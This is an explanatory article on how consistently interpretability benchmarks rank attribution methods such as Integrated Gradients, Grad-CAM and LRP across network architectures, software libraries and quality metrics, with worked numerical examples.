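# Consistency of interpretability benchmarks across neural network architectures and application domains

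## What do interpretability tools produce, and what would make their benchmarks consistent?

Interpretability tools are programs that explain what a neural network does. A neural network computes its output through a long chain of simple arithmetic steps. The numbers used in those steps (its weights) are learned from examples, so reading them reveals very little about why the network gave a particular answer. An explanation method takes a trained network, and usually one input, and returns an account of what the network relied on. Dozens of these methods exist, and they often disagree about the same prediction. Researchers therefore build benchmarks, which rank explanation methods using fixed sets of networks, inputs and scoring rules.

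A typical benchmark covers a few networks of similar design and one kind of data. People then apply the winning method to other networks and data, but it is an open question whether the methods would rank the same there. "Consistent" also has at least five meanings, which are easy to confuse.

### One classifier, one image

The most common explanation methods are attribution methods, which score each feature of the input (a pixel, a word, a column of a table) for its contribution to the output. An image classifier, for instance, is a network that takes a photograph x, with pixels xᵢ, and returns a score for each possible label. F(x) is the score for one label, such as "pomeranian". An attribution method applied to F(x) returns a number for each pixel or region, and software usually displays these numbers as a heatmap over the photograph.

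Occlusion is the easiest to follow. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across photographs and recorded the classifier's output at each position. One photograph showed a dog and a ball. When the square covered the dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply, and with the ball still in view the most probable label became "tennis ball". For a patch p of pixels the formula is

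occlusion(p) = F(x) − F(x with p replaced by grey)

Occlusion requires no access to the network's internals, so it works on any network architecture. It assumes that the network's response to a photograph with a grey hole in it is a fair guide to its response to the intact photograph. Training images rarely contain such holes, so part of the drop in the network's output may come from the image being unusual. Occlusion also tests one patch at a time. If either of two wheels is enough for the label "car", hiding one wheel changes almost nothing, so both wheels score near zero.

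Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used calculus instead of trial and error. The gradient ∂F/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the label's score changes when pixel i changes by a tiny amount, and one backward pass through the network yields it for all pixels at once. The saliency map is the size of that gradient:

saliencyᵢ = |∂F(x)/∂xᵢ|

In a colour image each pixel has three such values, and the map keeps the largest. The idea is that close to x the network behaves almost like a linear formula, where a large coefficient marks an important input. A related method, gradient×input, multiplies the signed gradient by the pixel's value.

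Both assume that the network is differentiable and that the slope at x is informative. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows that the slope is not always informative, using a network with a single input, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. The slope at x = 2 is therefore zero, so saliency assigns no credit to the network's only input.

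Their own method, Integrated Gradients, adds up the slopes along the whole way to x from a reference input x′, which stands for "feature absent" (for photographs, usually a black image):

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

As α runs from 0 to 1, the photograph fades in from black. In the one-input example, with x′ = 0, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the integral is ½ and the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1, the full change in the output. In general, the scores of all the inputs add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, software approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

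The method assumes differentiability and a sensible reference input. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) work through f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1). With the reference (0, 0), each input receives ½, but with the reference (1, 0), the first input receives 0 and the second receives 1. The total is 1 both times, and both answers are correct because they describe different comparisons. Under a black reference, a pixel that is already black has xᵢ − x′ᵢ = 0, so it always receives zero attribution, even in a picture where the blackness is what matters.

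Grad-CAM works from a layer inside the network. A convolutional network passes the photograph through many layers, and a late layer holds a stack of feature maps, small grids that each respond to some pattern at each location. Write Aᵏ(u,v) for the value of map k at grid position (u,v), and Z for the number of positions. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, average the gradient over each map to get a weight, and then add up the weighted maps:

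wₖ = (1/Z) × Σ ∂F/∂Aᵏ(u,v), summed over all positions (u,v)

heat(u,v) = ReLU( Σₖ wₖ Aᵏ(u,v) )

The ReLU keeps only positions that raise the label's score. In a picture of a cat and a dog, the Grad-CAM map covered the cat for the label "tiger cat" and the dog for "boxer", while an older gradient-based technique produced nearly the same map for both. Grad-CAM maps are coarse, 14 by 14 cells on the networks VGG and AlexNet, and software enlarges them to the size of the photograph. Grad-CAM relies on the assumptions that a cell in a late layer still corresponds to the same place in the photograph and that one averaged gradient fairly summarizes a whole feature map. The user must also choose the layer.

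The four methods differ greatly in running time. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) timed them on eight image networks. One explanation took on average 27 milliseconds with Grad-CAM, 32 with saliency, 480 with Integrated Gradients and 11 seconds with occlusion. Running time also affects how the benchmarks are run. To keep the computation manageable across all methods and networks, the team cut the repetitions in one metric from the default 100 to 20 and used a single random seed throughout.

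### Circuits and sparse autoencoders

A heatmap highlights parts of the input, but researchers who study language models often want to know which parts of the network produce a behaviour, so they look for circuits. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a circuit as a subgraph of the network's computation, made up of some of its components (nodes) and some of the paths along which information flows between them (edges). *MechRL* (2026) describes the usual search. The researcher chooses a behaviour, a dataset that elicits it and a metric for its strength, decides how finely to divide the network, and then removes the parts that don't affect the behaviour, which can mean searching tens of thousands of edges. The standard check is ablation, which means removing or replacing a part to see what changes. By the criterion in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language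 Models* (2026), a circuit explains a task if the model behaves the same on the task's dataset when everything outside the circuit is ablated. The dataset's examples are the only definition of the task, so a circuit for addition may be a circuit for those examples only. The workflow also returns a single circuit even when the model solves the task in several ways.

Sparse autoencoders supply smaller units to work with. According to the superposition hypothesis, which *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) gives as a reason why interpretability is hard in practice, networks store more features than they have dimensions by placing them in nearly perpendicular directions. A single neuron then takes part in many unrelated features. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites the first network's internal activations, a list of numbers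 a, as a sum

a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

The directions d₁ to dₘ form a large dictionary, and training pushes most of the strengths f to zero for any given input. Researchers hope that each direction then has one meaning that a person can put into words. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) notes that these features allow a finer analysis in circuit research, but add so many nodes that intervening on them directly becomes impractical.

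### How the design of the network gets in the way

Convolutional networks slide small filters over the image, so the output of each layer is still laid out like a picture, and Grad-CAM relies on that layout. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token, and uses attention to let every token draw on every other. In the original design, an extra "class token" collects what the network needs for the label. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2020), in *Captum*, describe a widely used software library of explanation methods and remark that Grad-CAM only makes sense for convolutional models. Nishankar and colleagues run it on transformers anyway, by folding the tokens back into a grid. Attention rollout, a method that multiplies the attention tables of successive layers, cannot run on convolutional networks because they have no attention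 tables. It also needs a class token, which only one of the seven transformers in Nishankar and colleagues' benchmark had.

State-space models, of which Mamba is the best known, read their input as a sequence and carry a running memory h from step to step:

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ and yₜ = Cₜhₜ

In Mamba the settings A, B and C depend on the input, as they do in VMamba, a version for images that unrolls the picture into four sequences and scans each one. An input xₜ therefore affects the output both as content and through the settings, and simple gradient methods miscount the result. *MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) identifies three components of Mamba where gradient×input scores stop adding up to the output. At one of them, where the network multiplies two signals together, the backward pass doubles the total. Its correction treats the input-dependent settings as constants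 during the backward pass, whereas *MambaLIFT* (Kakati and Puhan, 2026) gives them a share of the credit. Both adapt older attribution methods to Mamba's special components. A benchmark that compares "the same method" on a convolutional network and on Mamba may therefore compare two different calculations from one family of methods.

### Five senses of "consistent"

The narrowest requirement for consistency is that the same method, applied to the same network and photograph, should return the same numbers in two software libraries, which does not always happen. Nishankar and colleagues measured how much Grad-CAM's maps change when the photograph changes slightly, where a lower score is better. On one vision transformer, the average score was 1.94 in their main run and 0.27 in a 100-image rerun with their own minimal code. They attributed the gap to the change of software and the choice of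 layer.

A repeated evaluation should also give the same score. But many methods and metrics use random masks or noise, so some spread between runs with different seeds is normal. We call this spread reseed noise. Averages can hide how fragile a score is. In the same rerun, a variant called Grad-CAM++ had a median score of 0.71 on one network but a mean of 276, because of a single image.

Another kind of consistency is agreement between quality metrics, the formulas used to score an explanation. Some aim to measure faithfulness, which is whether the explanation reflects what the network used. Others aim to measure robustness to small changes in the input, or localization, the share of the heatmap that falls on the object. These metrics need not produce the same ranking, and changing one detail of a metric can be enough to change its ranking. Kakati and Puhan tested faithfulness on VMamba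 by replacing pixels and observing how the output changed. Their method scored significantly higher than MambaLRP when they replaced pixels with an average colour, but the advantage disappeared when they used blurred pixels.

A ranking may also have to hold on another architecture, such as a vision transformer when the original test used a convolutional network. This is the most studied form of ranking transfer.

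The broadest requirement is that the ranking hold in another domain, meaning another field of application and kind of data, such as medical scans, text or credit records instead of everyday photographs. Even parts of the methods themselves change between domains. A black image can acceptably represent the absence of information in a photograph, but an income of zero in a credit record is highly informative. In 2020, Kokhlikyan and colleagues warned that many quantitative metrics rely on assumptions about the domain of the dataset.

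A benchmark can meet one of these demands and fail the next. For example, it can give identical scores every time it is run on one network but rank the methods differently on another. Evidence about transfer also depends on the software and the repeated runs behind it. If scores shift with the seed or the library, the rankings on two architectures will differ even where the methods behave alike on both, and it is easy to mistake this noise for an effect of architecture.

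Even if rankings agreed perfectly, the raw scores would still not be comparable. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) shows why with two linear models. One adds up four inputs with weights 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, the other with weights 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. When all inputs equal 1, both models output 1, and the weights are the exactly correct attributions. A common faithfulness score removes the inputs one by one, the most important first, and averages the total fall in the output after each removal. The falls are 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0 for the first model, which average 0.75, and 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0 for the second, which average 0.90. Both explanations are perfect, and the scores differ only because the second model relies on fewer inputs. Trained language models differ even more. On one dataset, the best reachable score averaged 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another,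 so a score of 0.25 would be close to the best possible for the first and poor for the second.

### Measuring how far two rankings agree

Because raw scores mislead, studies of transfer usually compare ranks, most often with Spearman's correlation. For n methods without ties, take the difference d between each method's two ranks, square the differences and add them up:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

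Here are five methods on two invented models.

| Method | Rank on model A | Rank on model B | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1 | 4 | −3 | 9 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Occlusion | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient×input | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Saliency | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The squares add up to 12. With n = 5 the denominator is 5 × 24 = 120, so ρ = 1 − 72/120 = 0.4.

A value of 1 means that the methods rank in the same order on both models. A value of 0 means that the two rankings have no overall tendency to agree or disagree. Negative values mean that methods that rank high on one model tend to rank low on the other, and −1 means that the order is completely reversed.

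In the invented example, four of the five methods keep their order relative to one another, and one method's fall from first place to fourth accounts for all the disagreement. That fall matters most to someone who only wants the best method, because the winner on model A is second from last on model B. The list is also very short. Of the 120 possible orders of five methods, 31 agree with a given order at 0.4 or better, so chance alone would produce a correlation that high about one time in four. Longer lists and more models make the figure more reliable. Nishankar and colleagues averaged the correlation over all pairs of their eight networks, using a localization metric, and got 0.35, which is a weak but real relationship, since randomly shuffled rankings gave 0.

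People who need an explanation seldom run a benchmark on their own network first. A library such as Captum lets them call any of its methods in much the same way, and they pick one with a good record. Much of that record comes from older convolutional networks such as ResNet and VGG. On ResNet-50, the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the box around the object in 98% of the test photographs. On EfficientViT-B2, a transformer with a cheaper form of attention, the figure was 55%, lower than the 61% expected for a point chosen at random. Someone who chose Grad-CAM for EfficientViT because of the ResNet result could not see the problem from the heatmap alone, because it still has a sharp peak, though the peak is now often off the object.

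## Does the same method give the same explanation in different software?

Choosing a method by its record only works if every library uses the method's name for the same calculation. *Software Frameworks for Explainable AI in Time Series Classification* (Peter, Gumpfer and colleagues, 2026) compared five methods across software packages that explain time-series classifiers, which are networks that assign a label to a sequence of measurements such as a heart recording. Four of the methods gave identical explanations in different packages, but the explanations from Integrated Gradients were almost unrelated.

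### Six frameworks and few independent implementations

In December 2025, Peter and colleagues ran five queries on GitHub and got 750 results. Removing duplicates left 589 repositories, and a filter for minimal popularity left 115. They reviewed these by hand and kept six frameworks, dropping packages that did not claim to support time series, offered too few methods and metrics, would not install as a Python package, or lacked documentation.

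| Framework | Explanation methods | Quality metrics |
|---|---|---|
| TSInterpret | 6 of its own, 10 from other libraries | none |
| tsCaptum | 5, all from Captum | none |
| SIGN-XAI-2 | 2 of its own, 9 reused; extends Zennit | none |
| Quantus | 26, all from Captum, Zennit and tf-explain | 36 of its own |
| time_interpret | 18 of its own | 17 of its own |
| XTSC-Bench | 16, through TSInterpret | 11, all from Quantus |

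Most of these packages are built on Captum and Zennit, which both work with PyTorch, a common framework for neural networks. Even time_interpret is not fully separate, because its source code (named tint in Python) imports Captum's internal helper functions for at least one method. Two packages that both call Captum agree because they run the same code, so their agreement is weak evidence that the code is right. The informative comparisons are between Captum and Zennit.

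Of the 52 metrics that Peter and colleagues counted, 44 can run on time series and six work only on images. Only two, Mask Information and Mask Entropy, were made for time series, and both need a known correct answer to compare the explanation with. Some of the general metrics assume that each feature matters independently of the others, but neighbouring moments in a heart recording depend on each other. This dependence also makes it unclear what "removing" one moment means.

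### The test on heart recordings

For the comparison, Peter and colleagues trained a convolutional network to tell healthy heart recordings from recordings showing right bundle branch block, a delay in the heart's electrical conduction. The network classified 97% of its test recordings correctly. The five methods were saliency, occlusion, feature ablation (which replaces features and records the change in the output), deconvolution (which is similar to saliency but modifies the backward pass) and Integrated Gradients.

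They ran Integrated Gradients once in TSInterpret, which calls Captum, and once in SIGN-XAI-2, which calls Zennit. Both runs used an all-zero reference input and 50 steps. Across 443 test recordings, the Spearman correlation between the two sets of scores averaged −0.14 and never exceeded 0.5. They also compared the top 5% of points in each explanation using the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of points in both lists divided by the number in at least one. The overlap averaged 0.26, so about 41% of the points in each list were also in the other. Two random lists would have an overlap of about 0.03.

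In the example the paper shows, only the Zennit-based version highlighted the M-shaped wave that cardiologists look for in this condition. A doctor would find that explanation more plausible, but it may not be more faithful, since the network may have learned to use something else.

The other four methods gave matching explanations once their parameters matched. The area under the ROC curve, the only metric that two of the packages implement separately, also matched. It is the chance that a randomly chosen relevant point scores higher than a randomly chosen irrelevant one. One metric is limited evidence, and Peter and colleagues cite an earlier survey that found substantial differences between implementations of metrics. They also note that five methods are too few to show how common such mismatches are.

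### How one name covers several calculations

Integrated Gradients compares the input with a reference, which is zero by default in both Captum and Zennit. What zero represents depends on how the user prepared the data. In raw pixels, zero is black. Many image networks expect pixels with the average colour subtracted, as in the example code of SIGN-XAI-2's *Extended variant of ZeNNit with SIGNed explanations*, so zero is the average colour. Two users who both report "a zero baseline" may therefore have compared the same photograph with different images.

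The software then has to approximate the integral. For the one-input network from the previous section, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the exact attribution at x = 2 is 1. Averaging the slope at 20 evenly spaced points (α = 0.05, 0.10, …, 1) gives 0.90, because only nine of the points fall where the function is rising. With 50 points the result is 0.96. Zennit defaults to 20 steps. Captum defaults to 50 and uses Gauss-Legendre quadrature, which spaces and weights the points unevenly. Xplique's *Integrated Gradients* uses the trapezoidal rule, which counts the two end points at half weight and would give 0.95 with 20 intervals.

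The libraries also differ in which output they explain. In Captum, the user selects an output by its index. By default, Zennit multiplies each output's gradient by that output's value and sums the results. For a network with outputs of 3 and −2, this gives three times the first output's gradient minus twice the second's, which differs from the gradient of either output alone.

Some implementations discard the sign of an attribution score. Captum's saliency function returns absolute values by default, while Zennit's plain gradient keeps the sign. Implementations also combine colour channels differently. Xplique takes the largest absolute value among a pixel's three channels, while SIGN-XAI-2's example adds the channels up. If the channels score 3, −3 and 0, Xplique's rule gives the pixel 3 and the sum gives it 0. For time series, Jang, Kim and Yang (2025) observe in *TIMING* that recent methods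 mostly estimate how much each point matters and neglect whether it raises or lowers the prediction.

Rescaling is harmless when it only divides all scores by the same positive number, because their order stays the same. TSInterpret's wrapper around Captum does more than this, applying temporal saliency rescaling by default, according to TSInterpret's *TSR* page. Peter and colleagues describe this as masking time points and features separately to get two relevance scores, then multiplying them. The result keeps the name of the original method, but its scores no longer have to add up to the change in the output.

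Occlusion has a setting that can reverse a patch's score. Zeiler and Fergus hid only the patch, whereas Zennit by default hides everything else. The car wheel from the earlier example scores near zero when the software hides only that wheel, but near the maximum when it shows only that wheel, because one wheel is enough for the model to assign the label.

The choice of layer can matter more than the choice of method. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, combined four photographs into a grid and measured how much of the positive attribution for a label fell on the photograph with that label. When they applied Integrated Gradients to the input pixels, positive scores were almost as likely to fall outside that photograph as inside it. When they applied it to the last convolutional layer, where people normally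 run Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients did about as well as Grad-CAM. A benchmark that runs each method at its usual layer therefore partly compares layers.

### Why the two versions of Integrated Gradients disagreed

Peter and colleagues do not identify the cause, and the libraries' documentation does not make it clear. They matched the reference input and the number of steps, but they do not report the integration rule, which output each library explained, or whether TSInterpret's rescaling was on.

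The integration rule is unlikely to explain the disagreement. At 50 steps, different rules usually give similar values, and they approach the same integral as the number of steps grows. An error of a few percent would not lower a correlation from near 1 to −0.14.

Losing the sign of the scores would fit the numbers much better. Suppose one version returned signed scores and the other returned their absolute values, with positive and negative scores equally common and equally large. The Spearman correlation would then be about 0. Half of the top 5% by absolute value would be strongly negative points, which the signed version ranks at the bottom. The two top-5% lists would therefore share half their points, giving a Jaccard overlap of 0.33. If the negative scores were somewhat larger than the positive ones, both figures would drop towards the −0.14 and 0.26 that Peter and colleagues measured.

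This is an inference from two averages, though, and there is evidence against it. Occlusion also produces signed scores, and TSInterpret offers it through the same wrapper, yet its results matched across frameworks. If the wrapper always discarded signs or always rescaled, those results should have differed too. The difference could also come from Zennit, which integrates a modified gradient instead of the ordinary one if the user gives it a set of propagation rules. Zennit's default choice of output could change the scores as well.

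Running Captum and Zennit directly on the same recordings, without the packages built on top of them, would narrow this down. So would checking completeness, which requires the scores to sum to F(x) − F(x′). If a version's scores miss that total by a wide margin, it has computed something else or altered the scores afterwards.

### Two networks that compute the same function

The software can also stay the same while the network is written differently. Sarpong and Commey define implementation invariance as the requirement that functionally equivalent models receive identical attributions. Integrated Gradients meets this requirement because it uses only the function's slopes, which are the same for any two networks that compute the same function.

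Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), Zennit's main method, does not always meet it. LRP starts with the output and passes it backwards layer by layer. Each neuron divides the relevance it receives among the neurons that feed it, so the total stays constant. A propagation rule determines the shares. The z⁺ rule counts only positive contributions:

share of input i in neuron j = (xᵢwᵢⱼ)⁺ / Σₖ (xₖwₖⱼ)⁺

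where (z)⁺ is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Here are two networks without activation functions:

Network A: y = 2x₁ + x₂

Network B: h₁ = 2x₁ + 3x₂, h₂ = 2x₂, y = h₁ − h₂

Substituting h₁ and h₂ gives y = 2x₁ + x₂ again, so the two networks give the same output for every input. At x₁ = x₂ = 1, that output is 3. In network A, the rule divides the 3 in the ratio 2 to 1, so x₁ receives 2 and x₂ receives 1. In network B, h₂ contributes negatively to y, so the rule assigns all 3 to h₁ and then divides it between x₁ and x₂ in the ratio 2 to 3. x₁ now receives 1.2 and x₂ receives 1.8, so x₂ ranks as more important than x₁. Gradient×input gives 2 and 1 for both networks.

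The z⁺ rule can also assign relevance to an input that has no effect on the output. If network B added a third input in h₁ and subtracted it again through h₂, the rule would still assign relevance to that input. Rao and colleagues point out that LRP could in this way spread relevance to parts of an image that have no connection to the output.

LRP's ε rule passes this test when its small stabilizing constant ε is close to zero. It weighs positive and negative contributions equally and gives 2 and 1 for both networks above. The γ rule matches the ε rule at γ = 0 and approaches the z⁺ rule as γ grows. Rao and colleagues tried several values and found localization highly sensitive to the choice. Describing a method only as "LRP", without its rules, is therefore incomplete. *Software for dataset-wide XAI* (Anders, Neumann and colleagues, 2026) compares libraries and lists only the ε variant for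 Captum, while Zennit lets the user assign a different rule to each type of layer.

This problem arises in real networks that use batch normalization, a layer that stabilizes training by shifting and scaling its inputs. After training, the shift and scale are fixed. If a layer computes 2x + 1 and batch normalization then subtracts 3 and divides by 2, the result is x − 1, which a single layer could compute. LRP can explain the two-layer and one-layer versions differently. *Breaking Batch Normalization for better explainability of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) proposes fusing the two layers before running LRP. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2022) treats this as one case of canonization, which means replacing a network with one that computes the same function but has a more convenient structure. Fusing takes extra steps when a ReLU sits between the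 two layers, and padding at the edges of an image also causes difficulties.

Even programming style can affect the explanation. PyTorch code can add two signals with a plus sign or a separate module and get the same sum. Zennit attaches its rules to modules, so it cannot attach one to a plus sign. ResNets contain many such additions, and Anders and colleagues provide a tool that temporarily replaces them with modules. According to SIGN-XAI2's *Getting started* guide, Zennit works only on models built entirely from modules, including their activation functions. When LRP ranks differently on two architectures, some of the difference may come from batch normalization and code structure.

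### What shared libraries fix and what they leave to the user

With a shared library, each team doesn't have to write its own version of a method, with its own mistakes. Zennit also includes ready-made rule sets based on recommendations in the LRP literature, and tools that merge batch normalization for common networks such as VGG and ResNet. For a new architecture, users may have to write these tools themselves.

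The right reference input, layer and output to explain depend on the user's question, so the library can only supply defaults, and a package built on top of it can replace them with its own. A paper that names only "Integrated Gradients", or even "Integrated Gradients in Captum", does not specify most of these settings, which is why several researchers have proposed reporting checklists.

Captum can run the completeness check for Integrated Gradients and return the size of the gap. A large gap usually means the user needs more steps. The check cannot detect a badly chosen reference input, because completeness holds for any reference. It also cannot detect rescaling by another package, because it runs inside Captum before the scores are passed on.

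## How is the quality of an explanation scored, and do the scores agree?

A team that has chosen a method, a library and settings still has to choose a quality metric. Nobody knows the correct explanation of an ordinary trained network, so a metric can only test for a property that a good explanation should have. For example, removing the pixels that the explanation marks as important should lower the network's output.

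In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) reviewed 1,459 publications and kept the 362 that introduced an automatic metric for scoring explanations, or a variant of one. They found more than 400 metrics and sorted them into 41 groups of similar calculations. Metrics in the largest group, which come from 119 publications, compare explanations with known or human-marked answers. Metrics from another 75 publications remove features in an order set by the explanation. At least half of the groups come from five or fewer publications each, and eight come from only one. Few metrics have a threshold for a good score, and researchers have not agreed on when to use each metric.

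The review does not test whether the metrics agree, but *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) does. Its benchmark, LATEC, scores the same explanations with 20 metrics. A method often ranked near the top by one metric and near the bottom by another. Much of this disagreement follows from differences in what the metrics calculate.

### Removing features in order of importance

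Deletion curves, like the removal score in the earlier comparison of two linear models, test faithfulness by replacing features with a reference value, starting with those the explanation ranks as most important. They plot the model's output after each step. If the explanation is faithful, the output should fall early, so a smaller area under the curve is better.

Take the classifier from earlier that needs only one wheel to recognise a car, and divide the photograph into four patches: front wheel, rear wheel, door and sky. Suppose the output is 0.6 if at least one wheel is visible, plus 0.3 if the door is visible, while the sky adds nothing. One method ranks the patches in the order door, front wheel, rear wheel, sky. Removing them in that order gives the outputs 0.9, 0.6, 0.6, 0 and 0. If straight lines join these points, the area is

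¼ × (0.9/2 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 0 + 0/2) = 0.41

Another method ranks the front wheel above the door. Its curve runs 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0, 0, with an area of 0.49. The curve stays at 0.9 after the first step because the rear wheel is still there. The method that put the door first therefore scores better on deletion.

The same test can run in reverse, removing the least relevant feature first. The output should then stay high for as long as possible, so a larger area is better.

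| Ranking | Most relevant first (lower is better) | Least relevant first (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Door, front wheel, rear wheel, sky | 0.9, 0.6, 0.6, 0, 0: area **0.41** | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.3, 0: area 0.64 |
| Front wheel, door, rear wheel, sky | 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0, 0: area 0.49 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0: area **0.71** |

The two orders of removal rank different patches first, even though nothing in the example is random or badly implemented. "Most important" can mean the door, because it is the only patch that lowers the output when removed alone, or a wheel, because it is the best patch to keep if only one can stay.

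An insertion curve starts from the reference image and adds features, most relevant first. With the same reference, removing the least relevant features first produces the same images in reverse order, so the area under both curves is the same. In practice the areas differ because insertion usually starts from a strongly blurred copy of the photograph.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) compares criteria that split in the same way. Two of them use only the set R of the k highest-scoring features:

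comprehensiveness = F(x) − F(x without R)

sufficiency = F(x) − F(R alone)

High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency scores indicate a faithful explanation. With k = 1, the door scores 0.3 on comprehensiveness and 0.6 on sufficiency, and the front wheel scores 0 and 0.3, so the door again ranks higher on one criterion and the wheel on the other. Different metrics can also share a name. LATEC has a metric called Sufficiency too, but it measures how often inputs with similar heatmaps receive the same label. Klein and colleagues point out that a sample of 50 ImageNet photographs will hardly ever contain several with the same label, because ImageNet has 1,000 labels.

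Areas from different tasks are not comparable either. When a network can no longer recognise anything, its output for the original label approaches 0 if there are many labels but 0.5 if there are only two, so every method gets a larger area on two-label tasks.

### Comparing the scores with the changes in output

Deletion curves use only the order of the attributions. Faithfulness Correlation also uses their size. It repeatedly picks a random set S of features, adds up their attributions aᵢ, and correlates the sums with the changes in output when those features are replaced:

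FC = corr over S of ( Σ aᵢ for i in S , F(x) − F(x with S replaced) )

A value of 1 is best. The user chooses how many pixels to replace at a time, and this number varies widely. *Rethinking Robustness* (Kiourti, Singh and colleagues, 2025) replaced half the pixels in small images of handwritten digits, but limited the number to 1,500 for chest X-rays to keep the running time reasonable. LATEC replaced 224 pixels at a time in photographs of about 50,000 pixels, which is less than half a percent. Turning so few scattered pixels black may barely change the model's output, leaving little for the attributions to correlate with.

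Infidelity is stricter. For a random change I to the input, it compares the change in output that the attributions predict with the real one:

infidelity = average over I of ( Σ Iᵢaᵢ − [F(x) − F(x − I)] )²

Lower infidelity is better. For F = 2x₁ + x₂, the attributions 2 and 1 give an infidelity of 0. Doubling them to 4 and 2 raises the infidelity but leaves every deletion curve unchanged. LATEC keeps only positive attributions and rescales each map before scoring it, so that methods with different units can be compared. Its infidelity scores therefore don't measure whether a method's original attributions match the changes in output.

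### Stability, location and simplicity

Max-Sensitivity measures robustness. It looks for the largest change in the explanation when no pixel changes by more than a small amount r:

Max-Sensitivity = max ‖a(x′) − a(x)‖ over all x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ r for every i

Software can't test every x′, so it samples a few (LATEC used ten). Lower scores are better, but a method that returned the same explanation for every input would score a perfect 0, so robustness alone is no evidence that an explanation is right.

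The Pointing Game measures localization by the test used earlier for Grad-CAM, where a hit means that the brightest pixel falls inside the box around the object:

Pointing Game = hits / number of images

Its energy-based form uses the whole map:

energy score = positive attribution inside the box / total positive attribution

If the brightest pixel is on a dog but 70% of the attribution is on the grass, the map scores a hit in the first version and 0.3 in the second. Both versions assume that the network uses the same parts of an image that people do, so a faithful map of a network that recognises boats by the water around them would score badly. Dembinsky and colleagues also warn that highlighting the centre of every image can score well on such tests.

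Other localization scores first turn the heatmap into a yes-or-no mask by applying a threshold. *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Aksoy, 2025) compared seven methods on 500 photographs of skin lesions, measuring the overlap between the mask and the lesion. LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on randomly altered copies of the input, came fourth at a threshold of 0.3 and first at 0.7. Its score was the same at both thresholds, but the other methods' scores fell as the threshold rose. Aksoy proposes averaging over 19 thresholds, which puts LIME second. This avoids choosing one arbitrary threshold, but the average still depends on how each method spreads its heatmap values between 0 and 1.

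Sparseness measures how concentrated a map is, using the Gini index that economists apply to incomes. With the absolute scores sorted from smallest to largest,

sparseness = Σ (2k − n − 1) |a|₍ₖ₎ / ( n Σ |a|₍ₖ₎ )

Four equal scores give 0, and the scores 0, 0, 0, 1 give 0.75. A related metric, complexity, is the entropy of the scores scaled to add up to 1. Neither formula uses pixel positions, so shuffling a heatmap's pixels would not change its score. Klein and colleagues noticed that, as a result, Grad-CAM and attention maps, which highlight compact regions, scored as more complex than maps of scattered dots. They advise caution with these rankings and suggest new metrics or user studies.

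### What to put in place of a missing pixel

As with occlusion, the output may fall only because the altered image is unusual. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) describes this as an underlying problem of deletion and insertion tests. A method can then score well by picking pixels whose removal disrupts the network, even if the network did not use them for its answer.

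*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proposed a way around this problem, called ROAR (RemOve And Retrain). The experimenter removes the highest-scoring pixels from every image in the dataset, trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. Blank pixels are not unusual for the new network, because it was trained on images that contain them. If its accuracy still falls, the removed pixels must have carried information about the label. The paper repeats the training five times for each method and each level of removal, so ROAR requires a great deal of computation.

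Another problem with retraining, which *GANMEX* (2020) points out, is that ROAR evaluates a series of new networks instead of the one being explained, so it mainly shows which pixels are informative in the dataset. If the original network ignored the car's door, a retrained one may learn to use it. When several features carry the same information, as the car's two wheels do, accuracy may not drop until all of them are removed.

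A more serious objection is that the shape of the removed area can reveal the class. If a method outlines birds precisely, removing the pixels it marks leaves a bird-shaped blank. The new network can learn to recognise the silhouette, so its accuracy stays high and the method gets a poor ROAR score because it was precise. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) raised this possibility, and *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) measured the effect. The 2022 paper trained a network on the masks alone, which are black-and-white images that show only which pixels are missing. The masks held almost as much information about the class as the masked photographs did.

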